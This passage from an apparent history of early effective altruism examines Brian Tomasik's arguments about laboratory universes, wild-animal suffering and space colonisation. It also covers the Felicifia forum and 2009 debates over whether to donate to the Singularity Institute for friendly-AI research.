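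One common approach is to count everything up to some moment, calculate the ratio, and see how it changes as that moment moves further into the future. On this approach, lab universes look insignificant. In a passage Tomasik quotes on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Guth says that natural inflation can multiply universes exponentially on time scales as short as 10⁻³⁷ seconds. Our universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so natural inflation has a head start of at least 4 × 10⁵⁴ such intervals. Artificial universes multiplying at the same rate would never catch up. And if suffering were as common in them as in natural ones, its share would not change.

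Tomasik replied that he had a strong intuition that adding universes does matter, though he could imagine giving it up if it turned out that only the measure was real. If reality is like an infinite checkerboard, he suggested, "adding squares" means nothing, because the board is the same afterward as before. But reality may be more like an infinite sea of bubbles. If there is a bubble above every whole number, and a second bubble is then added above every multiple of 25, there seem to be more bubbles than before, even though mathematicians would say that both collections are the same size.

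The two analogies rest on conflicting principles. Suppose there is an infinite line of people in which every fourth person suffers, and a second world with the same people in which every second person suffers. The second world seems clearly worse, because persons 2, 6, 10 and so on have been harmed and nobody has gained. Yet both worlds contain infinitely many people who suffer and infinitely many who don't, so each person in one can be paired with someone in the other who has the same fate. The worlds are therefore equally good if only the overall pattern matters, as on the checkerboard, but not if individuals matter, as with the bubbles. I find it easier to give up the checkerboard principle, since it would permit someone to make infinitely many happy people miserable.

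That supports Tomasik's argument but isn't enough to establish it. The people in a lab universe would not otherwise exist, so the comparison also requires his principle that creating a suffering life is bad in itself. The bubble example is also persuasive partly because the bubbles are on a number line. Among the first 25 numbers there were 25 bubbles and now there are 26, an increase of 4 percent. No such percentage exists for universes, because they aren't arranged in a line.

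Shulman's position has difficulties too. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, warns that theories which add up value risk paralysis in an infinite world, because they seem to imply that it never matters what anyone does. If existing infinite suffering makes lab universes irrelevant, it seems to make rescuing a drowning child irrelevant as well. One possible reply is that an infinite universe contains infinitely many near copies of each of us, who tend to make the same choices, so a decision to help could affect the share of suffering everywhere. Tomasik mentions this possibility and grants that such actions might achieve more than creating universes.

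Later work has not settled the dispute. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that infinities "puncture the dream of a simple, bullet-biting utilitarianism". He also argues that they shift attention from the finite, if astronomical, stakes that Bostrom described in 2003 to infinite ones. Tomasik had made the same shift in 2008, but without a way to compare infinite outcomes.

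If the number of universes matters, natural inflation is a far larger problem than any laboratory. Pearce writes on HedWeb that suffering would then be increasing exponentially, and that abolishing it in our pocket universe would be "a purely local phenomenon". Tomasik wondered whether an advanced civilization could slow inflation, but had never seen a proposal for doing so. He guessed that increasing the production of universes would be easier than reducing it, and that most civilizations would prefer to increase it. He therefore thought he might prefer people who don't focus on suffering to accept Shulman's view, which would give them less reason to build lab universes.

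### Tiny probabilities and infinite stakes

The argument also assumes that a small chance of infinite harm outweighs everything else. Tomasik accepted this in 2008. He told Hoover Hog that he had become a Christian because of Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal punishment outweighs any finite loss, but that new evidence could change his mind. He would give five dollars to a stranger who made an absurd threat with enormous stakes if a sound calculation supported it. He was also interested in funding research on effects beyond the observable universe.

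multifoliaterose used lab universes to test the usual case for reducing existential risk. In a typical calculation, a billion dollars lowers the risk by one in 100,000 and saves 10²⁰ years of healthy life in expectation, or 10¹¹ years per dollar. Because the figure is so large, even someone who thinks the calculation is probably wrong may feel bound to accept its conclusion. But the same reasoning seems to imply that people should devote all their resources to either promoting or opposing lab universes. Someone who expected those universes to be bad on average might even want existential risk to increase.

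Replacing infinity with a very large finite number does not help, as multifoliaterose points out, and it is far from obvious that the good and bad universes would cancel out. Leaving the decision to a friendly AI might not help either, since an AI that respected human values might create universes just because some people find the idea cool. Some commenters on the post took the conclusion as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong somewhere. One said that the reasoning, taken to its logical extreme, meant trying to stop people from creating baby universes instead of working on friendly AI.

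## "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" (2009) and the spread of wildlife into space

Tomasik expected laboratory universes to contain vast suffering partly because he thought most animals on Earth suffer more than they enjoy. He posted his main essay on the subject, "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering", in July 2009 under the name Alan Dawrst. The journal *Relations* published a revised version under his own name in November 2015. Ten years later, Google Scholar listed 215 citations of that version, according to the encyclopedia article *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*. Most of the essay is about animals alive today, which suffer from hunger, disease, predators and early death, but towards the end it discusses what humans might do to animals elsewhere in the universe.

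### An environmentalist changes his mind

In *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik recalls that he grew up an environmentalist, was president of his high school's environmental club for three years and imagined becoming an environmental lawyer. When he began to care about animal welfare in May 2005, he assumed that protecting wild habitats was good for the animals in them. That July he read that insects might be able to suffer, and the spider webs in his basement began to look horrible to him. By October he had written to ask Peter Singer whether a utilitarian would have to support destroying the rainforest if many insects live for a few days or weeks and then die painfully.

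The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already raised the general question in a 1995 article, which proposed "welfare biology", a science of how well wild animals' lives go. He also argued for what he called the Buddhist premise, that suffering outweighs happiness in nature, because most species have more offspring than can survive to maturity. Tomasik found the article through a footnote in a paper about diet. In the summer of 2006 he wrote his own mathematical analysis, which he now calls overly complicated, and in 2007 he published an essay that grew out of it.

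The philosopher Oscar Horta worked on wild-animal suffering at the same time as Tomasik, though he is often named alongside Ng as a forerunner. Horta wrote to Tomasik in early 2008 because he wanted to cite a paper on vegetarianism. Tomasik mentioned his essay on wild animals, and Horta agreed that the issue was important and went on to publish academic papers about it. Horta argued in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* that if suffering prevails in nature, people who care about animals may have reasons against environmentalism that outweigh the reasons for it. Horta (2015), first published in Spanish in 2011, treated the misery of animals as part of the problem of evil.

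### Ten thousand eggs

The central argument rests on simple arithmetic. A female bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a season. Suppose one lays 10,000 in her lifetime and the number of frogs in her pond stays about the same across generations. On average, two of her offspring survive to breed, replacing her and her mate, and the other 9,998 die before breeding. If even ten survived to breed, the population would grow fivefold every generation and soon outgrow the pond's food supply.

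The same reasoning applies to any stable population, and most small animals have a great many young. Tomasik's 2015 article *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* quotes lifetime figures from a book by Fred Hapgood: a lioness might have 20 cubs, a mouse 1,000 young, a cod a million or more, and an oyster perhaps a hundred million. Biologists have traditionally called the strategy of producing many short-lived offspring "r-selection".

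Early death implies a surplus of suffering only under further assumptions. Suppose that half of the bullfrog's eggs never develop far enough to feel anything, and that the rest hatch, live for a few days in a roughly neutral state and die in pain. There would then be about 5,000 painful deaths for two surviving adults. For the family's total to be positive, each adult's net happiness would have to exceed about 2,500 times the suffering of one tadpole. If only one egg in a hundred produces an animal that can feel, the figure falls to about 50, which is much easier to reach.

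A lot depends on when young animals start to feel. Tomasik relied on a 2005 report by the European Food Safety Authority, which concluded that fish and amphibians that are well developed at hatching have a working nervous system, and the potential for awareness, for some time before they hatch. He also cited experiments on a species of lizard whose embryos can hatch within seconds and sprint away when something disturbs the nest. The experiments are weaker evidence than the report, because an embryo could respond to vibration without feeling anything. Tomasik claimed only that a "nontrivial fraction" of the young are probably conscious when they die.

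Small animals are so numerous that even a small chance that they can suffer matters. Tomasik estimated that there are about 10¹⁸ insects, compared with roughly 24 billion farmed land animals. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that insects can suffer should therefore count the equivalent of 10¹⁶ suffering insects, more than 400,000 for each farmed animal. Tomasik conceded that these numbers would matter less if the intensity of an experience depends on brain size. He still thought that people who hear "wild animals" should picture ants, tiny fish and copepods (small crustaceans abundant in the sea) rather than lions or gazelles.

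For larger animals he used a different test, which is still in the web version, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009). He would give up several years of his own life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild, so he guessed that most animals that live less than about three years have bad lives overall.

An obvious objection is that animals with such bad lives would kill themselves, and they don't appear to. Tomasik answered that most animals probably don't understand death, that they have no painless way to die, and that evolution favors a will to live whether or not life is pleasant. He also pointed out that hens in battery cages seldom kill themselves, although many people who care about animals think those hens would be better off dead. The comparison with hens is persuasive, at least to readers who already accept the usual case against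 factory farming.

### What future humans might do

Tomasik rejected the idea of "policing nature" in a pamphlet on his website, Reducing Suffering (2014), which still directs readers to the essays of "Alan Dawrst". He argued that most of the animals that suffer are small, live in the oceans and are hard to reach, and that nobody knows how to help them. He instead recommended research into which animals can feel and whether they suffer more than they enjoy. The answers could then guide decisions about habitats and, more speculatively, about spreading life into space.

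The essay gives this last subject much more weight. In the web version, Tomasik calls the suffering in nature today tragic but says it "pales by comparison" to the good or harm that technologically advanced descendants might do. He fears they may terraform planets, send out microbes or run simulations containing sentient animals, without giving much thought to the animals. He concludes that the "#1 priority" should be to ensure that future human intelligence prevents wild-animal suffering instead of multiplying it.

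Tomasik last edited that version in May 2020, but the ending was not a late addition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's Spanish translation, *La importancia del sufrimiento de los animales salvajes*, cites nothing later than 2009 and contains the same comparison and the same top priority. It also lists terraforming and directed panspermia as dangers, but its third danger is that an advanced civilization might create infinitely many universes in a laboratory. A later revision replaced the laboratory universes with simulations.

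Other revisions moved the essay in the same direction. The early text suggests that general progress in artificial intelligence and nanotechnology might help humans relieve suffering in nature. The later versions warn that faster progress in artificial intelligence and neuroscience could bring new kinds of suffering, and that it may be better to wait until humans have the institutions and wisdom to control these technologies. They even include an argument for protecting the environment, which is that limiting climate change might improve the chances of compromise among the major powers that develop advanced AI.

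Tomasik is also more cautious in the early text about whether wild animals' lives are generally worth living. He calls the question "not obvious" and calls for research, while in the 2015 article he claims "strong reasons" for thinking that most of these lives are not worth living. By his own account he had believed this since 2006, so the change was in how firmly he was willing to say it in this essay.

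In every version, he advises activists to persuade other people to care about wild animals. This is an example of values-spreading, or trying to improve the far future by changing what people care about rather than by making human survival more likely. Concern for wild animals would encourage research now, and it might make people more careful centuries later, when they could spread life to other planets. But the subject could also put people off. Meat-eaters often bring up the cruelty of nature to make vegetarianism look absurd, and someone who might have given up eggs could lose interest after hearing that ants matter too.

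In 2009 Tomasik thought this risk worth taking, because he saw no great loss in delaying an animal movement that only ever dealt with farms, laboratories and pets. Later he recommended starting with the most receptive groups, such as philosophers, scientists, transhumanists and animal activists. He made an exception for the message "don't spread wild-animal suffering to space", which he thought general audiences might accept more easily because it was new to them and required no change in their daily lives.

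### Terraforming, microbes and virtual wildlife

Tomasik devoted a separate essay to the space argument in April 2014, *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, adapted from an unfinished conference paper. It criticized, among others, scientists who wanted to spread life. One of them, Michael Mautner, had proposed a "panbiotic ethics" in 2009, which held that people should maximize the total amount of life in the future, measured in kilogram-years. A tonne of bacteria that survived for a million years would count as a billion kilogram-years.

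Mautner supported this by observing that all organisms behave as if their purpose were to survive and reproduce. Tomasik replied that "the purpose of life" can mean either what living things collectively tend to bring about or the goals that people should choose for themselves, and that the first does not settle the second. This seems right, since evolution also produced parasites that eat their hosts alive, and few people consider that a reason to help the parasites.

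Terraforming is the more concrete danger. Tomasik drew on Martyn Fogg's 2011 review of ideas for terraforming Mars. Fogg thought that a Mars with animals would likely remain a distant possibility, but that the early steps would be useful in themselves. A thicker atmosphere, for instance, would block some cosmic rays and let settlers manage without full pressure suits. People might therefore begin terraforming for practical reasons and only later decide whether to add animals.

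Directed panspermia would cost much less per planet. Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that life on Earth might have begun this way. Stars like the Sun had existed for about 6.5 billion years before the Earth formed, long enough for a civilization to arise elsewhere. A rocket traveling at a thousandth of the speed of light could cross 100,000 light years in 100 million years, and frozen bacteria might well survive the trip, although mice or humans probably would not. Crick and Orgel thought the senders might have acted out of "missionary zeal". They opposed sending life from Earth for the time being, mainly because the target planets might already have life.

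Microbes alone would not cause the suffering that worried Tomasik. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, holds that only conscious beings can be better or worse off, and bacteria presumably aren't conscious. A capsule of bacteria sent to another planet would lead to suffering only if the bacteria took hold, avoided extinction and evolved into animals that can feel. On Earth that took billions of years. A civilization that kept expanding would probably reach the planet and put it to some other use long before then.

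Tomasik thought biological wildlife would probably be a minor part of the problem. In the 2014 essay he doubted that a civilization advanced enough to scatter microbes across the galaxy would do so without also sending out self-replicating machines. He expected digital minds to dominate, and thought these might include wild animals in virtual worlds. In a later online discussion he said that terraforming and panspermia, if they happen at all, will be fairly brief and followed by a much longer artificial future. He brought them up largely because they sound less strange than digital suffering and because people were already debating them. In the same discussion he largely agreed with the animal advocate Jacy Reese that farm animals are a closer analogy to most future suffering than wild animals are.

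This makes the wildlife argument partly a way to introduce a less familiar one. The wildlife argument still matters for Bostrom's premise that future lives would be worth having. If colonists took ecosystems with them, even a classical utilitarian might conclude that the colonized planets were bad overall, provided that suffering outweighs happiness in nature.

### Does suffering outweigh happiness in nature?

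The philosopher Michael Plant thought that nobody could know. In *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, an essay from about the end of 2016, he objected that Tomasik dwelt on the worst moments of animals' lives. The 2015 article describes a lioness taking five or six minutes to suffocate a zebra. Plant noted that a zebra can live for 25 years. If the rest of its life is mildly pleasant, he calculated, each minute of dying would have to be about 2.2 million times as bad as an average minute is good for the death to outweigh the life. (This includes the time the zebra spends asleep. Leaving out eight hours a night brings the figure down to about 1.5 million.)

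For the zebra, this is a good reply to anyone who weighs pleasure and pain roughly equally. It works much less well against people with an extreme exchange rate. Tomasik has said his own rate would be roughly a million to one, and at that rate a minute of suffocation would need to be only one and a half times as intense as a minute of grazing is pleasant. The calculation also does little to answer the argument about eggs. A fish larva that lives for three days and takes an hour to die has only 71 other hours to make up for it, and it may be hungry for many of them.

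Plant discussed small animals separately and accused Tomasik of a "bait and switch". He said readers feel sorry for the zebra and then find that the conclusion depends on flies. Plant granted that the average fly's life seems to contain few good moments, if any. But he suspected that animals with thousands of young need less capacity for feeling than animals with a few, in which case the animals with the worst lives may feel the least. He reasoned that a zebra has to learn from pain because so much depends on each foal, while enough flies will survive even if they all act automatically.

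Plant also complained that Tomasik counted the suffering of prey but left out the enjoyment of predators. He argued that several lions may enjoy eating one zebra, and that their enjoyment continues after the zebra is dead. A reader of the essay replied that a lion's enjoyment of its food is one of the ordinary pleasures of being an animal, like a zebra's enjoyment of grass, so adding it separately counts it twice. Plant answered that he had not tried to add anything up, and that lions probably enjoy their food more than zebras do, since they have to risk injury to get it.

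The deepest objection was about measurement, since two people may know all the biology and still have no way to settle whether a zebra's pains outweigh its pleasures. Imagining oneself as the animal does not help much either. Plant noted that he would not want to be a rock star, but that this does not show that rock stars are miserable.

Tomasik's reply on Reducing Suffering accepted some of this and conceded more than Plant had asked for. He did not believe there is any objective fact about how intense an experience is. One could count how often certain brain cells fire, he argued, but choosing that or any other measure is a moral decision. He said the balance in nature is probably negative by the values of a significant minority of people, and less clear by the values of many more.

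Plant thought that this ended the debate and undermined the original essay, because Tomasik could hardly claim that there is more suffering than happiness if there is no fact about how pleasures compare with pains. Plant has a point, since the 2015 article reads as a claim about how much suffering exists and never mentions that the answer depends on the reader's values. But Plant's own position, that nobody can know the balance, offers little reassurance to someone considering filling a planet with animals.

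Ng's 1995 article made the one attempt to prove that suffering must dominate enjoyment, using a mathematical argument based on assumptions about what an animal expends to produce each. Groff describes in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom* how he and Ng later found an error in the argument. Once the error is corrected, either suffering or enjoyment can dominate. One reason is that the model implies that each instance of suffering should be less severe when suffering is more likely. This suggests that failure may hurt less for animals like the bullfrogs, nearly all of whose young fail.

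Tomasik congratulated Groff on the correction. He said he had never considered Ng's proof more than an extremely weak argument, and that friends had told him as early as 2006 that it was too speculative. He thought many people believe suffering predominates for the simpler reason that most young animals die soon after birth, but he allowed that this intuition might be mistaken too.

More recent critics of spreading life have tried to make their case without claiming that nature contains more suffering than pleasure. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a manuscript from August 2025 or later, points out that earlier writers, from Tomasik to Oscar Horta and Mat Rozas, all relied on that claim. Its author thinks that even a surplus of pleasure would not be enough. Bringing animals into existence exposes them to serious harms that they cannot consent to or easily escape, and the pleasure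 mostly goes to different animals from the ones that starve. Many people would refuse to create a happy city if its happiness depended on the endless torment of one child, and a new biosphere would have far more victims.

This broadens the case considerably, but it may rule out too much. Humans cannot consent to being born either, and some have terrible lives, so a very strict version of the principle would also rule out having children. The manuscript does not specify how strict the standard should be. Its argument requires only a standard that ordinary parents can meet but nature cannot, because most of the young in nature die almost immediately.

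### The value of wild nature

Some people would want to spread wildlife even if it suffered, because they value living things or ecosystems for their own sake. The philosopher Oskari Sivula sketched this position in 2022 without defending it. On this view, a galaxy with life is better than an empty one, whatever the balance of happiness and suffering. Sivula noted that this view will not convince people who worry about suffering unless they also value the existence of life very highly. In 2025 he added that risking such suffering could be reckless, since suffering is known to be bad, while the value of living things and ecosystems is only plausible.

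According to the recent manuscript, it is also presumptuous to decide that other beings should be born for the sake of some good unrelated to how their lives would feel to them. That is a fair reply to anyone who says the animals themselves would benefit. But people who value ecosystems for their own sake don't have to say this. They can admit that the animals would suffer for something other people value, and argue that its value justifies the suffering. A reply to them has to address whether it does.

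Spreading only bacteria and plants might be a compromise, since they also count as life. Mautner's kilogram-years need not include animals, although he said that people may wish to maximize conscious life in particular. Sivula has called for research on how to spread life with little or no suffering. Success is doubtful, according to the manuscript, because pain is a simple and effective way of keeping animals away from danger, and natural selection would probably favor it again on another planet. This is a good reason not to let bacteria evolve unattended, but it applies less to a garden on Mars that people look after.

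The question became slightly less hypothetical in 2025, when Erika DeBenedictis and colleagues argued in *Nature Astronomy* for serious research into terraforming Mars, though other scientists doubt that it can be done.

### The logger argument

If it would be wrong to create wildlife on Mars because wild animals suffer so much, then it may seem that people should also get rid of the wildlife on Earth. Most people find that conclusion outrageous, and some take it as proof that the worry about Mars is mistaken. The manuscript calls this the "logger argument", after the phrase "logic of the logger", which Tyler John and Jeff Sebo used in 2020 for the idea that people should destroy animals' habitats for the animals' own good. According to the manuscript, nobody has made exactly this argument in print, but versions of it are very common in conversation.

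"The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" replies that most people think it wrong to conceive a child while planning to abandon it, but nobody concludes from this that orphans should be killed. Beings that already exist usually try to stay alive, which gives others a reason not to kill them. That reason does not apply to beings that do not exist yet. John and Sebo add that exterminating animals would probably worsen the values of the people who did it.

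That answer works for anyone who sees a moral difference between killing and not creating. It is less useful to a strict utilitarian, for whom only the total counts. A strict utilitarian could also shrink wild populations without killing, for instance with contraceptives, and the comparison with orphans hardly applies to that.

Tomasik was in this position, and he accepted part of the conclusion. In 2009 he wrote that in some or even many cases "preventing existence may be the most humane option". He thought vegetarians should find the idea familiar, since they would rather a broiler chicken never lived than spent 45 days in a crowded shed. His reservations were mostly practical, as many people love wilderness and he did not want to turn them against reducing suffering.

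These practical reasons mostly don't apply to planets without life, which have no animals to kill and no local ecosystem to miss. According to the manuscript, people who leave Mars empty can also change their minds in a thousand years, but life would be very hard to remove once it had spread across a planet. Milan Ćirković, who calculated the highest of the figures that Bostrom mentioned in 2003, answered in 2019 that keeping humans on Earth would not help animals much, because if humanity stayed and died out, wild animals would go on suffering here and on any other planets where they exist.

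## The Felicifia forum and the question of funding AI research

Much of the early argument about wild animals, laboratory universes and humanity's survival took place on Felicifia, the name of three successive websites. Seth Baum published the first post on his personal blog on 3 September 2006. In December he moved to Felicifia.com, a group blog and forum where Pearce was also active. Activity had died down by August 2008, and Baum asked the remaining members what to do with the site. Sasha Cooper compared forum software, and in October Cooper and Ryan Carey opened a new forum, according to Timelines. Tomasik registered on 28 October, and his interview about laboratory universes is dated the next day.

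Most of the surviving discussions come from the 2008 forum and could easily have been lost. Tomasik (2012) pointed out in *Felicifia backups* that the Internet Archive had saved the site only six times in 2011 and not at all since that July. Carey then copied the whole forum. The forum closed to new members in October 2014 and went offline in 2018, but Louis Francini has kept a public archive since 2020. Tomasik's posts there now appear under his real name, but "Alan Dawrst" still appears where replies quote them.

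### One of four communities

Jacy Reese, now Jacy Reese Anthis, discovered Felicifia as a high-school student in rural Texas. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis 2022) describes it as one of at least four communities that merged into effective altruism between 2008 and 2012. The others listed are the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) and the forum Less Wrong; the charity evaluator GiveWell; and two Oxford organizations, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Anthis names 15 Felicifia members who stayed in the movement after 2012, including Ord and Will MacAskill, who founded the Oxford organizations, as well as Shulman, Horta and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later imprisoned for fraud.

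EA Forum's *Felicifia* lists three ideas that Felicifia members discussed before the ideas became central to effective altruism: earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), the welfare of wild animals, and whether to donate now or invest and donate later. The EA Forum's entry on Tomasik credits his essay "Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money" with the first explicit argument for earning to give. In January 2010 Anthis asked Felicifia members which careers would suit a utilitarian still in high school. The replies described three paths: earning to give, working directly for a cause, and building the movement. Anthis says effective altruists still use this division.

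Other histories differ from this one on when Felicifia was founded and how long it stayed active. Anthis lists the four communities in order of founding and puts Felicifia third, because he counts from 2008. Counting from Baum's community site, as EA Forum does, makes Felicifia slightly older than GiveWell, which dates from 2007. Anthis also says most of the discussion had moved to Facebook by about 2012, whereas according to EA Forum, Felicifia was active until the middle of the decade.

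The forum's influence is harder to establish. Anthis's list includes only people who stayed, so it shows that many effective altruists passed through Felicifia but not that they owed their views to it. Ord helped found Giving What We Can and Shulman wrote papers for SIAI, so both would probably have joined the movement anyway. Bankman-Fried is a clearer case, since he credited Felicifia with introducing him to effective altruism. The histories also aren't independent of each other, since EA Forum cites Anthis's essay and Anthis thanks Carey and Cooper for comments on a draft. Anthis also concedes that it is extremely difficult to know whether the movement would have emerged without any particular group. Felicifia's most distinctive contribution was probably its interest in wild animals and in the possibility of a bad far future.

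### Where to give $15,000

All three ideas that EA Forum lists come up in one thread from the summer of 2009. Tomasik had planned to earn money in the corporate world, invest it until he was "older and wiser", and then pay for projects that reduce suffering. He now saw financial reasons to start giving sooner, such as Microsoft's matching of its employees' donations to American charities. On 5 July, in *Charities*, Tomasik (2009) asked what various organizations could do with an extra $15,000. He most wanted to promote concern for wild animals, but he knew of no charity that did so.

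Tomasik discussed three alternatives. One was Vegan Outreach, which hands out booklets about factory farming. He had estimated that each dollar it received prevented between 2 and 358 slaughters, along with up to 51 years of life on a factory farm. Another was a campaign to extend the American law on humane slaughter to chickens. About 9 billion chickens were slaughtered each year, so a new law would affect roughly 200 billion over 20 years. Making their slaughter a quarter less painful would be equivalent to preventing 50 billion slaughters. If $10 million raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points, each dollar would prevent the equivalent of 2,500 slaughters. This exceeded his highest figure for Vegan Outreach, but the comparison left out life on the farm, and he thought the booklets did more to change attitudes in the long run.

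The third was SIAI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had founded in 2000. It aimed to ensure that any artificial intelligence smarter than humans would be "friendly", meaning that it would act according to human values. Tomasik offered no calculation for SIAI but asked which research a donation would pay for, whether that research would happen anyway, and whether he could direct his money toward subjects such as "dystopic future scenarios".

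Two weeks later, after much private email, he announced that he was leaning toward SIAI and opened a second thread on whether other utilitarians should support it. He argued first that research is valuable because a small improvement in understanding can completely change which action is best, as he had found when he realized that animals feel pain. He added that if some other kind of being also suffers, and outnumbers all beings known to suffer by orders of magnitude, helping it might be more important than anything utilitarians were doing.

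He then argued that humans might one day affect many orders of magnitude more beings than will ever live on Earth. He thought the chance of this was small but not negligible, so the expected value of influencing it was probably still enormous. He agreed that the scenario might be highly improbable, that SIAI's influence on it might be minuscule and that friendly AI might be unachievable, but he thought the potential consequences still dominated the calculation.

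SIAI also let donors choose a project. Tomasik had arranged one for a paper on "acausal trade", the idea that agents who cannot communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other's choices. He thought it would especially interest people who wanted to prevent vast amounts of suffering, possibly even in places that humans could never reach. SIAI said around that time that $1,000 paid for nearly a month of a research assistant's work, so $15,000 would have paid for a little over a year.

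Tomasik's main objection to his own plan was that few people shared his values. He gave heavy weight to pain and cared about animals much more than most people did. An AI that was friendly by ordinary human standards might be influenced by deep ecology, the view that nature is valuable in itself, or might give too little thought to animals. It could then fill the universe, or new universes, with wildlife. Research on how to make good decisions would be useless or even harmful if people used it to pursue the wrong goals. He therefore asked at what point promoting concern for wild animals would be better than supporting AI research.

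Tomasik answered that several people at SIAI leaned strongly utilitarian, so their philosophy overlapped with his far more than the general public's did. This only partly addressed his fear, which concerned attitudes to nature. A utilitarian who believed that most wild animals have good lives would have a strong reason to create more of them. Being able to choose which project to fund was a better answer, because it didn't depend on what the staff believed. But Tomasik concluded that SIAI's general funds were probably an excellent choice too.

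### Discounting a long shot

The most detailed opposition came from a member who wrote as Arepo. By 15 August, Tomasik had committed to SIAI for one year, and he warned that further criticism probably wouldn't change his behavior. Arepo replied that the stakes were high enough to justify trying, even if the chance of persuading him was small.

Tomasik and Arepo disagreed about how to treat uncertainty. Tomasik imagined a choice between a charity certain to produce 10 units of good and another with an 80 percent chance of producing nothing and a 20 percent chance of producing 60. The second has an expected value of 12, so he would choose it. Arepo thought real choices rarely resemble this. In Arepo's example, you can give a hungry beggar $10 today, or give $21 to a courier who will deliver it tomorrow but has a 50 percent chance of keeping it all. Using the courier has an expected value of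 $10.50. But the courier might have an accident, a friend who told you the odds might have misunderstood the terms, and the beggar might find food before tomorrow. After Arepo put rough numbers on these and two other possibilities, the expected value fell to $4.37.

Arepo then listed 17 factors by which to discount the value of giving to SIAI. AI might arrive much later than expected (multiply by 1/2), or differ so much from what SIAI imagined that its solutions would be irrelevant (1/3). SIAI might already have enough wealthy donors (1/8). Even an ideal solution might be a worse use of resources than work on other problems (1/100). The last factor concerned God. Arepo did not multiply the factors, but the product of the other 16 is about one in 29 million.

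Tomasik agreed with several of these points but answered that even if the multiplier were 10⁻¹⁵, trying to affect the future of humanity would still come out far ahead of the Fred Hollows Foundation, the blindness charity Arepo had used for comparison. Multiplying Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ lives per century by 10⁻¹⁵ still leaves 10²³, before allowing for how little a single donation changes the odds.

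This reply proves too much, because if dividing by a thousand trillion makes no difference, hardly any evidence about SIAI's competence could make a difference. It also gives no reason to prefer SIAI to other groups with a remote chance of affecting the far future. Vegan Outreach was one such group by Tomasik's own reasoning, since the people it persuaded might later object to spreading wild animals.

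One of Arepo's factors, 3/4, allowed for the possibility that life contains more suffering than happiness, in which case an AI that wiped it out would be doing good. But multiplying by 3/4 only shrinks the benefit, and the possible harm must also be subtracted. If there is a one-in-four chance that human survival would be bad, its expected value is three quarters of the possible good minus one quarter of the possible harm, which may be less than zero. Tomasik soon shared this worry. In *My donations past and present*, he recalls fearing in 2010 and 2011 that SIAI's work against extinction might do more harm than good. He stopped giving to it, though he later changed his mind again.

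The factor about God was partly a test of Tomasik's consistency. He had said in 2008 that Pascal's wager had made him a Christian, and Arepo suggested that a Christian should consider that God might plan to recreate humanity if it destroyed itself. Tomasik now put the probability of Christianity far below 1 percent. He called it dangerous to distort one's beliefs for a reward, because better information about such questions was so valuable. He conceded that acting as though Christianity were true would require him to take God's plans into account. He said he was risking hell to avoid selfishly hurting others, so he did not always choose the option with the largest possible payoff.

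Carey, by contrast, was bothered most that Tomasik supported SIAI in the name of utilitarianism, and would have much preferred a case based on moral duties. Arepo disagreed, arguing that a utilitarian who was making a mistake might eventually notice it. A member called LadyMorgana, who read the thread in July 2011, was surprised by Carey's remark because by then she and many utilitarians she knew saw supporting SIAI as a very utilitarian thing to do.

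### Can anyone judge such research in advance?

A skeptic in a related thread asked how anyone could know what speculative research was worth before it was finished. Because such research depends on reasoning instead of new data, the skeptic argued, reliably estimating the value of its conclusions seems to require having already reached them, in which case the research no longer needs funding. The skeptic added that organizations studying how best to use the world's resources have to judge their own claim to those resources, and will probably overrate it.

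Another member answered that every researcher who applies for a grant has this problem, and that the usual solution is to look at past work. For example, people can reasonably expect that the next paper by the philosopher David Chalmers has a good chance of being insightful. Donors could similarly judge the importance of a representative sample of SIAI's work, make predictions about its future work and check them later. The member saw bias as a reason for more careful research on existential risk rather than less research.

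The comparison with grants answers the claim that nobody can estimate anything in advance, but it works less well as a defense of SIAI. A sample of papers can show whether knowledgeable readers find them insightful, but donors wanted to know whether the papers made a catastrophe less likely, and no track record could show that yet.

In an online exchange that blakestacey reposted on awful.systems, a site hostile to this circle, Shulman recommends two articles by Yudkowsky on existential risk. A user called "gaverick" is inclined to agree with Shulman about AI but asks for something more rigorous, because Yudkowsky's essays were too informal to impress the people he sent them to. This user was probably Jason Gaverick Matheny, whom earlier versions of the EA Forum's entry on Felicifia list as a contributor.

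Professional charity evaluators at GiveWell faced the same question. GiveWell's 2010 blog post *Singularity Summit* mentions several requests for its opinion of SIAI. The writer was interested in the people around SIAI because many of them thought analytically about how to do the most good, but knew the subject only from two blogs and conversations with SIAI's president. In 2012 co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained on Less Wrong why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend donating to SIAI.

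The skeptic on Felicifia preferred to work on nearer dangers such as climate change, meteor impacts and oil shortages, particularly because these might push countries into a war that humanity could not survive. People already knew a good deal about these problems, and solving them might also make the world rich enough to pay for research on more distant risks later.

The defender of futurist research agreed that people interested in the far future tended to neglect such dangers, perhaps because they seemed boring, but thought economic growth might itself increase existential risk, for instance by bringing dangerous technologies sooner. The defender also thought that comparing near and distant risks was the kind of question that needed more study. Humanity spent almost nothing on such questions, and SIAI was cheap even compared with research on happiness. This argument is more modest than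 Tomasik's and more convincing, because it supports only a little more research and doesn't require astronomical numbers to outweigh every doubt.

### Friendly to whom?

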